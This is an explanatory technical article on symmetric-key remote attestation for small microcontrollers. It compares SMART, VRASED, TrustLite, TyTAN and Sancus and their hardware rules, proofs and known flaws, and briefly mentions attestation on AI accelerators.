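# Symmetric-key remote attestation for devices without public-key hardware, and its use on AI accelerators

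## Remote attestation with a shared secret key

Remote attestation is a procedure for checking over a network what software a device holds. The party doing the checking, called the verifier, sends a request to the device, called the prover. The prover measures its own memory and sends back the result, which the verifier compares with the result expected from an uncompromised device. The verifier has to allow for malware that is already running on the prover and trying to pass the check.

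Researchers developed the method for small devices that run unattended, such as electricity meters, medical implants and factory controllers. Makers of such devices rarely put security first because of limits on cost, size and power, and De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *VRASED*, consider it unrealistic to expect the devices to keep malware out. Attestation is meant to detect the malware afterwards instead. The usual example in this literature of why detection matters is the worm Stuxnet, which reprogrammed industrial controllers and damaged the machinery they ran.

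Laptops and servers usually attest with public-key signatures. Since the SMART design appeared in 2012, a separate line of research has developed attestation for very cheap chips, using a single secret key that the device shares with its verifier. VRASED added machine-checked proofs in 2019.

### The exchange

For example, an electricity meter might have a program that fills 4,096 bytes of memory. The utility company, acting as the verifier, keeps a copy of the program it installed. The meter and the utility share a secret attestation key, K, which the manufacturer loaded at the factory.

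1. The utility draws a fresh random number, the challenge, and sends it to the meter. The request can also name the range of memory to measure, the attested region, if the two sides have not fixed it in advance.
2. A small attestation routine on the meter feeds the challenge and the 4,096 bytes through a function that also takes K as an input. Out comes a tag of 32 bytes.
3. The meter sends the tag back.
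4. The utility runs the same function, with the same key and challenge, over its own copy of the program. If the two tags agree, the meter's memory held the expected program when the routine read it.

Changing a single byte of the program produces a completely different tag. Malware also can't reuse a tag it recorded earlier, because that tag was computed for an earlier challenge. The challenge doesn't have to be random as long as it never repeats, and *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) allows a counter that only goes up.

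The utility cannot recover the memory contents from the tag, so in this version it needs the full expected contents, called the reference value, to compare against. In RFC Editor's *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, a specification for Arm microcontrollers, the device instead lists a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of its software in a small document, and the cryptographic protection covers that document. The verifier then needs only a list of acceptable hashes, and its policy can accept any release in a series of patches.

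A match covers only the attested region at the time of the measurement. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* points out that a match does not make the rest of the system trustworthy or stop an attacker from changing the device a moment later. A program with a security hole will also pass if it is the program the verifier expected.

### Why there has to be a secret

Suppose the meter had no key and simply returned a hash of the challenge and its memory. Because hash functions are public, malware that had taken over the meter could keep a clean copy of the old program in spare memory, or fetch one from an accomplice over the network, and hash that copy together with the challenge. The meter would then return the correct answer while still infected. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues rule out plain hashes for this reason in *SMART* (2012).

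A key helps only if the malware cannot read it. Work in this field usually assumes that the attacker controls all the ordinary software on the prover and can read any memory the hardware does not specifically guard. Hiding K in ordinary memory therefore does not work, and neither does encrypting it there, because the decryption code would be exposed to the same attacker. The hardware has to distinguish the attestation routine from all other code on the chip and let only that routine use the key. In SMART, a small circuit does this by unlocking K for one program in read-only memory.

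*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* defines this requirement formally. A protocol consists of three algorithms. Setup produces the key K. Attest(K, s) computes a token from the key and the device's state s, which includes the challenge. Verify(K, s, α) accepts a token α exactly when α = Attest(K, s). The attacker controls the device, may obtain valid tokens for many other states, and wins by producing a valid token for the state that the verifier expects. The protocol is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins with more than negligible probability.

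An attacker can try to make a compromised device pass attestation in two ways. The first is to compute the token without the genuine routine, which requires K or an intermediate value that reveals K. The second is to run the genuine routine but make it read something other than the device's true contents, for instance by moving the malware partway through the run to avoid detection. Keeping K secret doesn't prevent the second attack, so the designs also restrict how the routine runs.

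### MACs and signatures

The keyed function in the example is a message authentication code, or MAC: a short tag that depends on a message and on a secret key. Sender and receiver hold the same key. The sender attaches the tag to the message, and the receiver computes it afresh and compares. HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function H. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, define it as

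HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

Here M is the message, K₀ is the key K padded to the hash function's block length (a key longer than a block is hashed first), and ipad and opad are two fixed byte patterns. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise exclusive-or, and ‖ means concatenation. The inner hash takes K₀ ⊕ ipad followed by the message, and the outer hash takes K₀ ⊕ opad followed by the inner result. Without K, nobody can feasibly find the right tag for a new message, so a valid tag shows that someone who knows K made it for this message.

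A device creates a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. The manufacturer can vouch for each device's public key by signing it, which produces a certificate. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer then needs to store only the manufacturer's public key, however many devices there are.

Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. The utility holds K, so it could have produced the meter's tag itself. This is harmless when the utility uses the tag for its own purposes, since it has no reason to deceive itself. But the tag is weak evidence for a court, a regulator or the customer unless they already trust the utility. Sönmez Turan and Brandão write that the assurance a MAC gives its receiver does not transfer to third parties, unlike the assurance from a signature.

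How much this matters depends on who needs to check the attestation. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* argues that a MAC is as secure as a signature for the verifier, and that the only likely advantage of signatures is that outsiders can check them. This seems to understate the difficulty of managing keys, since each new device adds a secret that must be sent to the verifier and stored there securely. The RFC Editor specification permits MACs but recommends against them, citing the infrastructure costs of key management and added protocol complexity.

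*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) offers one partial remedy for the problem of outsiders. Each industrial device attaches a second tag to each report, using a key that only the device holds at the time. The device releases this key only after the machine that collects the reports has signed a record that fixes what each one contained. Anyone can then check the second tag, and it is too late to forge one. The scheme still depends on public-key signatures, though it needs far fewer of them.

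### Software, hardware and hybrid designs

Every attestation scheme depends on some part of the device, called the root of trust, that must work correctly for the reports to be believable. The literature sorts schemes into three classes by what the root of trust consists of.

Software-only attestation uses no secret, because malware could read any secret stored on a chip without protective hardware. Instead, the verifier sends the device a challenge and times its answer. The device computes the answer with a checksum routine designed to have no idle time, so malware that has to redirect the routine to a clean copy of memory takes measurably longer. *MADEA* (2025), a malware detection system for consumer gadgets, uses this method because it works on devices already in people's homes. However, the verifier needs a direct link to the device, since network delays would hide the timing difference.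 The device must also get no help from a faster machine during the check, an assumption that El Defrawy and colleagues call "adversarial silence", and the attacker must not have installed faster hardware. Researchers have also broken several of these schemes.

The conditions are easier to meet inside a single computer. *SAGE* (2022) applies the method to a GPU. A trusted program on the host's main processor sends the GPU a series of challenges, times the answers, and accepts the GPU only if the checksum is correct and on time. The host program and the GPU still need a shared secret key after the check succeeds, which they set up then to authenticate the commands that follow.

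Hardware attestation is done entirely by dedicated circuitry or a specially extended processor. The best-known example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records measurements of the software a computer loads and can sign the record. Another is Intel's SGX, which runs trusted programs in protected regions of the main processor. Such hardware gives stronger guarantees than timing-based attestation, but it is expensive for low-end devices. El Defrawy and colleagues note that a TPM costs nearly as much as the low-end microcontroller it would protect.

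Hybrid designs compute the MAC in ordinary software and add only enough hardware to protect the key and the routine that uses it. The aim is to match the security of dedicated hardware at a much lower cost. SMART was the first hybrid design for low-end microcontrollers. These designs require changes to the chip, so they can't be used on devices that have already been made.

The boundaries between the classes are loose. *ESAU* (2026) lists the Sancus architecture as a hybrid, while De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues count it as pure hardware because its MAC routine is implemented in circuitry. They also placed Arm's TrustZone, which splits a processor into a trusted and an untrusted half, among the hardware features too expensive for low-end devices. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon now build their scheme on TrustZone-M, the version for microcontrollers, which a growing number of commercial chips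 include.

### The low-end device and the price of public keys

SMART and VRASED are designed for very small devices. Both run on the Texas Instruments MSP430, a microcontroller found in cars, utility meters and consumer goods. It has one core and 16-bit addresses, so it can address about 64 KB of memory, of which between 2 and 16 KB is working memory. It typically runs at 8 to 25 MHz. It often has no operating system, and nothing on the chip separates one program's memory from another's.

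Public-key arithmetic is slow on such a chip. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues compare their routine with one run of Curve25519 key exchange, a common elliptic-curve method for agreeing on a shared secret. The table lists their cycle counts and the time each operation would take at 8 MHz.

| Operation on an MSP430 | Clock cycles | Time at 8 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Attest 4 KB with Sancus (MAC in hardware) | 1.3 million | 0.16 s |
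| Attest 4 KB with VRASED | 3.6 million | 0.45 s |
| One Curve25519 key exchange | about 9 million | about 1.1 s |
| Attest 4 KB with SMART | 9.2 million | 1.15 s |

The comparison is only a rough guide to how long a signature would take, partly because a key exchange is a different operation. A device that signs its reports also has to hash its memory first, so signing adds to the measurement time. Measurement time grows in proportion to the amount of memory. At VRASED's rate of roughly 880 cycles per byte, measuring 32 KB would take about 29 million cycles, or 3.6 seconds at 8 MHz, and a signature that took another 9 million cycles would add less than a third to that time. SMART's routine takes as long to process 4 KB as the key exchange takes.

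Code size is probably the better argument for a shared key. VRASED's routine occupies about 4.5 KB of read-only memory, nearly all of it HMAC code, and a signature algorithm would add to that. In SMART, the memory that holds the routine accounts for most of the added chip area. In *Symmetric key algorithm based Initial Attestation*, Hu, an engineer at Arm, proposes an HMAC option for the most constrained Arm devices because leaving out the public-key ciphers shrinks the firmware and its memory use, but warns that the option may not suit cases that involve third parties.

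None of these groups regards shared keys as better in principle. El Defrawy and colleagues note in a footnote that public-key cryptography could improve key management if minimality were not the primary goal. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* observes that a private signing key needs the same secure storage as K, and that switching to signatures requires no additional security features on the device.

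AI accelerators, the data-center GPUs and similar processors that train and run AI models, can easily support public-key cryptography. NVIDIA's GPUs already sign their attestation reports with a private key, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. The symmetric designs have become relevant to accelerators for other reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines proposals for chips to report what they run to a regulator, and considers these proposals still in need of research. Das and colleagues also point out that a quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures now in common use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) responds to that threat by proposing pre-shared 256-bit keys on accelerators, though to license the chips rather than attest their software.

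## SMART: a key that only one program in ROM can read

In SMART, the chip lets an instruction read the attestation key K only if that instruction is stored in one fixed block of read-only memory (ROM), and the attestation routine is the only program in that block. TrustLite and VRASED later built on the same idea.

### How the chip guards K

The design adds four parts to a microcontroller: the ROM that holds the routine, a small separate memory that holds K, an access-control circuit on the memory bus, and logic that erases memory whenever the chip resets.

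The circuit monitors the program counter, which holds the address of the instruction that the processor is executing, and the address that this instruction would read. It compares each with a pair of fixed bounds. If the address to be read is inside the key memory and the program counter is outside the ROM, the chip resets immediately.

Suppose the ROM occupies addresses 40,000 to 45,999 and K starts at 46,000. An instruction at 41,200 can read K, but the same instruction at 12,000 causes a reset, so malware cannot read K by copying the routine into ordinary memory and running it there. The check needs no operating system or privilege levels.

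But malware can still jump into the ROM. An attacker would like to run only the instructions that load K, then take back control while K is still in a register. *Return-oriented programming* is a general way to do this: the attacker strings together fragments of existing code by planting false return addresses on the stack, the memory area where a program records where to resume after each function call. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* describes how this would work against an attestation routine. Malware jumps to the start of a function inside the routine instead of calling it. A jump leaves no return address on the stack, so when the function ends, the processor takes whatever value the attacker put there and continues from that address.

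SMART blocks this by also requiring the program counter to enter the ROM only at the routine's first instruction and leave only from its last. The hardware enforces both rules by checking whether the previous instruction was also in the ROM. Malware therefore cannot run only part of the routine.

A reset could leak the key, because memory can keep its contents through a restart. Malware could force a reset by breaking a rule, or wait for a power failure, and then search memory for what the interrupted routine had left behind. Attackers had already recovered keys from microcontrollers in this way. SMART's hardware therefore erases all data memory and registers at every boot, before any software runs.

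### The routine step by step

The verifier's request contains a challenge, the start and end addresses of the attested region (a and b), an address x, and a flag. If the flag is set, the device must run the code at x after measuring the region.

1. It disables interrupts. An interrupt is a signal, for example from a timer, that makes the processor put its current program aside and run another piece of code, called a handler.
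2. It reads K and starts the HMAC computation. No command is needed to unlock K, since the program counter is already in the ROM.
3. It feeds in the request's parameters: a, b, x, the flag and the challenge, along with the addresses for optional input and for the result.
4. It feeds in the attested region, byte by byte.
5. It writes the finished tag to ordinary memory.
6. It erases its temporary variables.
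7. If the flag is set, it jumps to x and leaves interrupts disabled. Otherwise it restores the earlier interrupt setting and returns.

Without the third step, malware could still use the clean-copy trick that defeats plain hashes, by having the routine measure a clean copy at another address. Because a and b go into the tag, the copy produces a different tag from the original. Including x and the flag likewise stops malware from having the right region measured and then making the processor jump to a different address.

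Any software on the device can call the routine, so malware can choose the conditions in which the routine starts. Malware could point the output address at the routine's own stack, so that writing the tag corrupts the routine's data. The routine therefore checks the stack pointer and the output address first. El Defrawy and colleagues also ran two existing tools over the code. CQUAL traces every variable computed from K, so that each function can zero them before it ends. Deputy adds bounds checks to memory accesses, and a failed check resets the chip. The routine is 487 lines of C, short enough to inspect by hand.

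### From eleven assertions to three goals

El Defrawy and colleagues call their security argument informal. It starts from eleven assertions, which differ a good deal in what supports them.

| | Assertion | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody can forge a tag or learn K from observed tags | Strength of HMAC |
| A2 | The attacker carries out no physical attacks | Assumption |
| A3 | Only code in the ROM can read K | Access-control circuit |
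| A4 | Nobody can modify the routine | ROM |
| A5 | The routine starts only at its first instruction | Access-control circuit |
| A6 | The routine ends only at its last instruction | Access-control circuit |
| A7 | Interrupts are off during the routine, and stay off if it jumps to measured code | Routine's code |
| A8 | Software on the device cannot extract K, and the routine leaves nothing derived from K except the tag | Routine's code and access-control circuit |
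| A9 | The tag reflects what the region actually contains | Routine's code |
| A10 | Any violation resets the chip and erases its memory | Reset logic |
| A11 | Running time and memory use do not depend on K | Routine's code |

The first step of the argument is to show that K stays secret. A3 rules out reading K directly, and A5 and A6 rule out misusing fragments of the routine. A10 covers traces of K left after an error. A11 covers malware that times the routine, because the HMAC code has no conditional branches and these chips have no caches whose behaviour could reveal K.

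If K stays secret, the three goals follow fairly directly. The first is *prover authentication*, which means the reply came from the right device. Only the device and the verifier hold K, and the challenge is new, so the device must have computed the tag after the request went out. The second is *external verification*, which means the region held the expected content. This holds because the tag was computed by the genuine routine, which could not have been changed or run in part.

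The third goal, *guaranteed execution*, means that the device ran the code at x. The tag alone can't show this, because the routine computes it before that code runs. But the routine goes straight to x after computing the tag, so malware cannot send the tag until the code at x has run. The verifier should set x equal to a, so that the device runs the code the routine has just measured.

An electricity meter could use this to prove a reading. The verifier asks SMART to measure and run a small function that reads the meter. The function places the reading next to the tag from this first run and calls SMART again to compute a second tag over both, which authenticates the reading. The published pseudocode appears vulnerable, however, because it leaves the first tag in ordinary memory after the function ends. Malware could put a false reading next to that tag, call the ROM routine itself, and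 get a valid second tag. The function could prevent this by erasing every copy of the first tag before it returns.

### What the argument leaves out

The attacker in this model works only through software and the network, and cannot alter the ROM, induce faults in the chip, or measure its power use or radio emissions. El Defrawy and colleagues suggest standard countermeasures against physical attacks, such as tamper-resistant coatings, and argue that physical access is unlikely in places such as factories and utility stations. This argument is less convincing for a meter on a customer's wall, because the customer can reach it and may want to tamper with it to lower the bill. Malware could also measure the power that the routine consumes if the device had a built-in battery gauge, but El Defrawy and colleagues assume that no such part is present.

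Direct memory access (DMA) is a more serious omission. A DMA controller moves data without involving the processor core, so the program counter can't be used to identify what is accessing an address. Malware could use DMA to move itself during a measurement and avoid detection. SMART assumes DMA can be turned off while the routine runs, but the routine has no step that turns it off.

### Two prototypes

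El Defrawy and colleagues added SMART to open-source versions of two chips, Atmel's AVR and the MSP430. One developer with no experience of the MSP430 design ported SMART to it in a week. The table gives the estimated chip area for a 180-nanometre manufacturing process, in gate equivalents, a unit based on the size of one simple logic gate.

| | AVR | MSP430 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of hardware code in the original core | 3,932 | 4,593 |
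| Lines changed for SMART | 151 | 182 |
| Area of the original chip | 103,000 | 128,000 |
| Area with SMART | 113,000 | 141,000 |
| Area of the attestation ROM | 10,300 | 12,700 |

The increase is about 10% on both chips. Apart from the ROM, almost all the changes were in the memory controller, so a manufacturer could probably add SMART to a processor core that it buys and cannot modify.

SMART's weaker point is speed. Measuring 1 KB took 2.3 million cycles, or 287 milliseconds at 8 MHz. Measuring 32 bytes took 48 milliseconds, which implies a fixed overhead of about 40 milliseconds per run. The earlier comparison gave 9.2 million cycles for 4 KB, which is four times the 1 KB result and so seems to count this overhead four times. Based on SMART's own timings, the figure is probably about 8.4 million. Measuring the 10 KB of working memory on the MSP430 prototype would take about 2.6 seconds,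 with interrupts off throughout.

The prototypes computed HMAC with SHA-1. Researchers have since found SHA-1 collisions, which are different inputs with the same hash. Collisions alone do not let an attacker forge an HMAC tag, because the attacker would also need K. Still, a new design would have little reason to choose SHA-1, and VRASED uses SHA-256.

### The interrupt flaw

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues found a mistake in SMART while verifying their own design, VRASED. They reported it in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018), the preprint of the VRASED paper. SMART treats disabling interrupts as atomic (a single indivisible step), but the instruction takes effect only after a short delay. They say this delay makes it possible to compromise K. Two of them, Karim Eldefrawy and Gene Tsudik, had also designed SMART.

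That passage doesn't describe an attack, but one might go as follows. Malware sets a timer so that an interrupt arrives during the delay. When its handler finishes, the processor restores the earlier settings, in which interrupts were on. The routine continues with interrupts enabled, and a second interrupt arrives while copies of K are in memory, where the handler can read them.

A footnote in the original SMART paper suggests that this would fail. It describes disabling interrupts as redundant for security, given A5 and A6, and useful only for avoiding unnecessary resets. To serve an interrupt, the processor has to leave the ROM from somewhere other than the last instruction. The circuit detects this, resets the chip and erases its memory, so malware gets neither K nor a tag.

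The footnote seems right about K, provided that the hardware enforces the exit rule. El Defrawy and colleagues extended the two chips' test suites to cover that rule. But other parts of their account seem to contradict the footnote. They assume in their attacker model that nobody can interrupt code in the ROM, and in the slides for their 2012 talk they list immediately disabling interrupts as one of the countermeasures that protect the key.

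The footnote also claims too much about guaranteed execution. Once the processor jumps to x, it is outside the ROM and the entry and exit rules no longer apply. Only disabled interrupts then stop a handler from rewriting the measured code before it runs. So A7 is necessary for the third goal, although the published argument for that goal cites only A6.

The flaw looks more like a mistake in the reasoning than a practical way to steal K from a complete SMART chip. But a chip that relied on the disable instruction and left out the exit check would be vulnerable. VRASED avoids the problem with a separate hardware rule that resets the chip if an interrupt arrives while the routine is running.

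### Which protections are necessary

In 2014 Aurélien Francillon (another of SMART's designers) and others tried to find the smallest set of protections that attestation needs. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* identifies five properties and justifies each by describing an attack that becomes possible without it.

- *Exclusive access.* Only the routine can read K. Otherwise malware reads it and computes tags itself.
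- *No leaks.* The routine leaves behind nothing derived from K except the tag. If K ⊕ ipad stayed in memory, for example, malware could recover K immediately, since ipad is public.
- *Immutability.* Nobody can change the routine. It has to run directly from ROM, because malware could alter a copy loaded into working memory.
- *Uninterruptibility.* Nothing can interrupt the routine. Otherwise malware in the second half of the region could wait until the routine had read the first half, move there, and restore the original contents of the second half. Reading the memory in random order does not help, because malware could interrupt whenever the routine picked its next address.
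- *Controlled invocation.* The routine starts only at its beginning. Otherwise malware could skip the step that disables interrupts.

The requirement that the program run uninterrupted shows how attestation differs from ordinary message authentication. In the attack described there, the genuine device computes a valid tag, but the conclusion that the region was free of malware is wrong.

The analysis then derives six hardware features from the properties: a check on access to K, reliable memory erasure, ROM, instructions that enable interrupts and disable them atomically, a check on entry to the routine, and a secure reset. The list omits SMART's exit check, so a chip with only these features would depend on the disable instruction being atomic. VRASED's designers later criticised this assumption, although the analysis does state it as a requirement.

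It claims that the five properties are minimal, but not the six features, since other combinations of hardware might provide the same properties. Even the claim about the properties is open to question, because TyTAN, described below, measures software safely with interrupts on.

### Three other ways to guard a key

*TrustLite* (Koeberl, Schulz and colleagues, 2014) replaced SMART's fixed circuit with a programmable table. Each entry specifies which region of code may read or write which region of data, so one entry can reserve K for the attestation program. A loader fills in the table at start-up and then makes it read-only. The manufacturer can thus update the attestation code, which SMART's ROM does not allow, and the chip can protect several programs at once. Interrupts stay on, and when one arrives, the hardware saves the protected program's registers to that program's own memory and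 clears them before the handler starts, which takes 21 extra cycles. A version with only SMART's features needs 394 registers and 599 lookup tables (the small logic blocks of a reprogrammable chip), about 7% and 4% of what the unmodified 32-bit processor uses. TrustLite protects K, but not necessarily the measurement. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that malware can escape detection on it by relocating itself.

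*TyTAN* (Brasser, El Mahjoub and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of table on devices that have to react within strict time limits, such as car controllers. It splits the work between two trusted programs. One hashes each protected program as it loads, and the other computes a MAC over the hash. Only the second can use the attestation key, which TyTAN derives from a master key in the hardware. The hashing can be interrupted, but until it is complete, the program being hashed cannot run and other software cannot access its memory. Attestation requires the measured memory to stay the same, and switching off interrupts is only one way to ensure that. In a simulated cruise-control system, loading and measuring a new program took 27.8 milliseconds, while two other programs kept running 1,500 times a second. But TyTAN's root of trust is larger than SMART's single routine, because it includes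 the software that manages the access table, handles interrupts and passes messages between programs.

Sancus, by contrast, trusts no software on the device. Noorman, Agten and colleagues, in *Sancus* (2013), put both the access control and the cryptography into hardware. Maene, Götzfried and colleagues describe the key derivation in *Hardware-Based Trusted Computing Architectures for Isolation and Attestation*. Each device has a master key fixed in the silicon. The hardware uses it to derive a key for each software provider, then derives a key for each program from the provider's key, the program's code and its location in memory. A modified program therefore gets a different key and cannot produce a valid MAC. This takes a lot of hardware for a small chip. Koeberl and colleagues count 586 registers and 1,138 lookup tables in the fixed part of Sancus, added to a processor that otherwise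 has only 998 and 2,322. The company that manages the devices also holds the master keys and can derive all the others, so every software provider has to trust it.

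## VRASED: the hardware rules and what was proved about them

VRASED has the same basic layout as SMART. Only a routine in ROM can read K, and a small circuit resets the chip if software breaks a rule. VRASED's main addition is a proof, where SMART's designers had argued informally from eleven assertions. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote VRASED's rules in a formal logic, then used one program to check that the circuit obeys the rules and another to check that the rules imply secure attestation. They believe VRASED is the first attestation design to be verified this way.

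VRASED starts from seven properties that the device must have. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* had already identified five of them: exclusive access to the key, no leaks, immutability, uninterruptibility and controlled invocation. VRASED adds *functional correctness*, which means that the routine always finishes and returns the right MAC, and *secure reset*, which means that software cannot find traces of the key after a restart. Storing the routine in ROM makes it immutable, a verified software library provides functional correctness, and the other five properties depend mainly on the circuit.

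### The attestation routine

The routine consists of a few lines of C and a library function that computes HMAC.

1. It copies K into a 64-byte buffer.
2. It computes the HMAC of the 32-byte challenge under K and stores the result in the same buffer, as a one-time key.
3. It computes the HMAC of the attested region under the one-time key and writes the 32-byte tag to a fixed address, replacing the challenge.

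The tag is therefore HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M), where Chal is the challenge, M is the content of the attested region, and KDF is the key derivation function in step 2. SMART put the challenge in the message instead, which prevents the replay of old tags equally well.

In the basic version, the manufacturer fixes the attested region when compiling the routine. If the verifier chooses the region instead, the routine can also include the region's boundaries in the key derivation, which blocks the clean-copy trick, as in SMART. An optional version of the routine also checks that the request came from the verifier.

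The HMAC function makes up 96% of the code in ROM. It comes from HACL∗, a cryptographic library that Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) wrote in F∗, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For each algorithm, they wrote a short specification based on the published standard and a separate, efficient implementation. F∗ checks that the two give the same result for every possible input. For SHA-256, the hash function inside VRASED's HMAC, they condensed a 25-page standard into a 70-line specification. A translator called KreMLin turned their implementation into 313 lines of C.

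HACL∗ comes with three guarantees.

- *Memory safety.* The code never reads or writes outside the memory allocated to it.
- *Functional correctness.* The code computes what the specification defines.
- *Secret independence.* Secret values never affect which branch the code takes or which addresses it accesses. F∗ enforces this by giving secrets their own integer type, which the code cannot compare or use as an array index. This blocks the most common ways of learning a key by timing a program.

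The library does not erase its temporary data when it finishes, because erasing takes time and an operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's memory. The MSP430 often has no operating system, so VRASED has to protect that data in hardware.

The guarantees also do not cover the cryptographic security of HMAC. The preprint by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues lists cryptographic security among the properties verified in HACL∗, but Zinzindohoué and colleagues state that they did not consider it. The mistake matters little because VRASED's security theorem assumes that HMAC is secure.

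### The hardware monitor

The circuit, called HW-Mod, receives seven signals from the processor. Its only output is a reset signal, which stops the processor before the next instruction runs. The table lists the names of the signals and memory regions used in the rules.

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PC | Program counter: the address of the instruction that the processor is executing |
| irq | On when an interrupt occurs |
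| Ren, Wen | On when the processor reads or writes memory |
| Daddr | The address that the processor reads or writes |
| DMAen | On when a DMA controller accesses memory |
| DMAaddr | The address that the DMA controller accesses |
| CR | The ROM region that holds the routine, from its first instruction (CRmin) to its last (CRmax) |
| KR | The ROM region that holds K |
| XS | A stack in working memory, reserved for the routine |
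| MR | The bytes that hold first the challenge and then the tag |
| AR | The attested region |

The reserved stack is the main change from SMART's memory layout. SMART's routine worked in ordinary memory, which the routine and the chip's reset logic had to erase. In VRASED, no other software can read the reserved stack, so copies of K can safely remain there, even after a reset. The designers could fix the stack's size at 2,332 bytes because HACL∗ keeps all its temporary data on the stack and uses a predictable amount of space.

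Before calling the routine, an application has to copy the challenge to MR, disable interrupts, save the stack pointer and point it at the reserved stack. VRASED includes a wrapper function that does this and restores the earlier state afterwards. The wrapper is unverified software, and malware can alter it. Altering it could cause a reset or a reply to the wrong challenge, but the rules are meant to ensure that it can't expose K or produce a valid tag for the wrong memory.

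### Linear temporal logic and the key rule

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes how a system may behave over time. It treats time as a sequence of steps, which here are clock cycles. Its formulas use the ordinary logical symbols ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (implies), together with four operators that refer to time:

- X φ means that φ holds at the next step.
- F φ means that φ holds at some future step.
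- G φ means that φ holds at every step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some future step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The rule that protects the key is:

G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ Ren ∧ (Daddr ∈ KR) → reset }

The part before the arrow is true when the current instruction is outside the routine, the processor is reading memory, and the address is in the key region, and the reset signal must then be on. Suppose the routine occupies addresses 40,000 to 45,999 and K occupies the 64 bytes starting at 46,000.

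| PC | Ren | Daddr | Must the chip reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,200 | On | 46,010 | No, the instruction belongs to the routine |
| 12,000 | On | 20,000 | No, the address is outside the key region |
| 12,000 | On | 46,010 | Yes |

HW-Mod enforces this rule with a *state machine*, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to its inputs. This one has two states, Run and Reset. It moves from Run to Reset when the three conditions hold, and turns on the reset signal in the same clock cycle. It returns to Run when the program counter reaches zero, which shows that the processor has finished resetting.

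### The other nine rules

The remaining rules have the same general form. Each formula in the table applies at every step, so the table leaves out the opening G.

| Rule | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | ¬reset ∧ (PC ∈ CR) ∧ ¬(X PC ∈ CR) → (PC = CRmax) ∨ X reset | The processor can leave the routine only from its last instruction |
| Entry | ¬reset ∧ ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ (X PC ∈ CR) → (X PC = CRmin) ∨ X reset | The processor can enter the routine only at its first instruction |
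| Interrupt | irq ∧ (PC ∈ CR) → reset | Nothing can interrupt the routine |
| Stack | ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ (Ren ∨ Wen) ∧ (Daddr ∈ XS) → reset | Other software cannot use the reserved stack |
| Write | (PC ∈ CR) ∧ Wen ∧ ¬(Daddr ∈ XS) ∧ ¬(Daddr ∈ MR) → reset | The routine can write only to its stack and to MR |
| DMA key | DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ KR) → reset | DMA cannot read K |
| DMA stack | DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ XS) → reset | DMA cannot access the reserved stack |
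| DMA pause | (PC ∈ CR) ∧ DMAen → reset | DMA cannot access any memory while the routine runs |
| Reset length | reset → (reset U PC = 0) ∨ G reset | The reset signal stays on until the processor has finished resetting |

One state machine with five states enforces the exit, entry and interrupt rules. Four of the states show whether execution is outside the routine, at its first instruction, in the middle, or at its last instruction. A normal run passes through them in that order. Any other sequence, or an interrupt inside the routine, leads to the fifth state, Reset.

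Because of the interrupt rule, VRASED's security does not depend on how quickly the chip disables interrupts. An application still disables them before calling the routine, but only to prevent an interrupt from resetting the chip and aborting the application.

The write rule prevents the routine from changing the memory it is measuring. It also resets the chip at the routine's first write to the stack if the caller has left the stack pointer outside the memory the routine may write to.

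DMA needs separate rules because a DMA controller uses its own address lines, which the key and stack rules do not cover. The pause rule stops malware from moving itself by DMA during a measurement, but it also blocks harmless transfers. A sensor that delivers its readings by DMA has to wait until the measurement ends, which takes about 0.45 seconds for 4 KB of memory.

The reset-length rule exists because a reset can take several clock cycles, and registers might still contain parts of K if the signal ended too early. The second half of the formula allows for a reset that never ends, since U alone would require the program counter to reach zero eventually.

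Malware can deliberately break a rule to reset the chip. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that this gives malware no new ability, because software can already reset an ordinary MSP430 by causing a fault.

### Soundness and security

The ten rules describe the circuit. To state what the whole device achieves, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define soundness and security.

*Soundness* means that the routine returns the correct tag for the memory as it was when the routine was called. In the formula below, "start" means PC = CRmin, "end" means PC = CRmax, and T is the correct tag, HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M).

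G { start ∧ (MR = Chal) ∧ (AR = M) ∧ (¬reset U end) → F [ end ∧ (MR = T) ] }

If the routine starts with M in the attested region and the challenge in MR, and reaches its last instruction without a reset, the formula requires MR to hold the correct tag for M at the end. Since the routine takes time to read the memory, this can hold only if nothing changes the attested region during the run. The formula is slightly weaker than its intended meaning, because F also allows the tag to appear at the end of some later run.

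Neither soundness nor the ten rules require the device to do anything useful, so a circuit that held the chip in reset forever would satisfy all of them. The evidence that VRASED returns tags comes from its designers running it on a reprogrammable chip with a small demonstration program.

*Security* concerns an attacker who controls all other software on the device. The definition takes the form of a game:

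1. The attacker may run the routine many times, with any contents in the attested region. It cannot change the region or MR while the routine is running.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge and gives it to the attacker, who can continue to run the routine.
3. The attacker returns a pair (M, σ), in which M is some memory content and σ is a tag.
4. The attacker wins if σ = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), M) and M is not what the device held.

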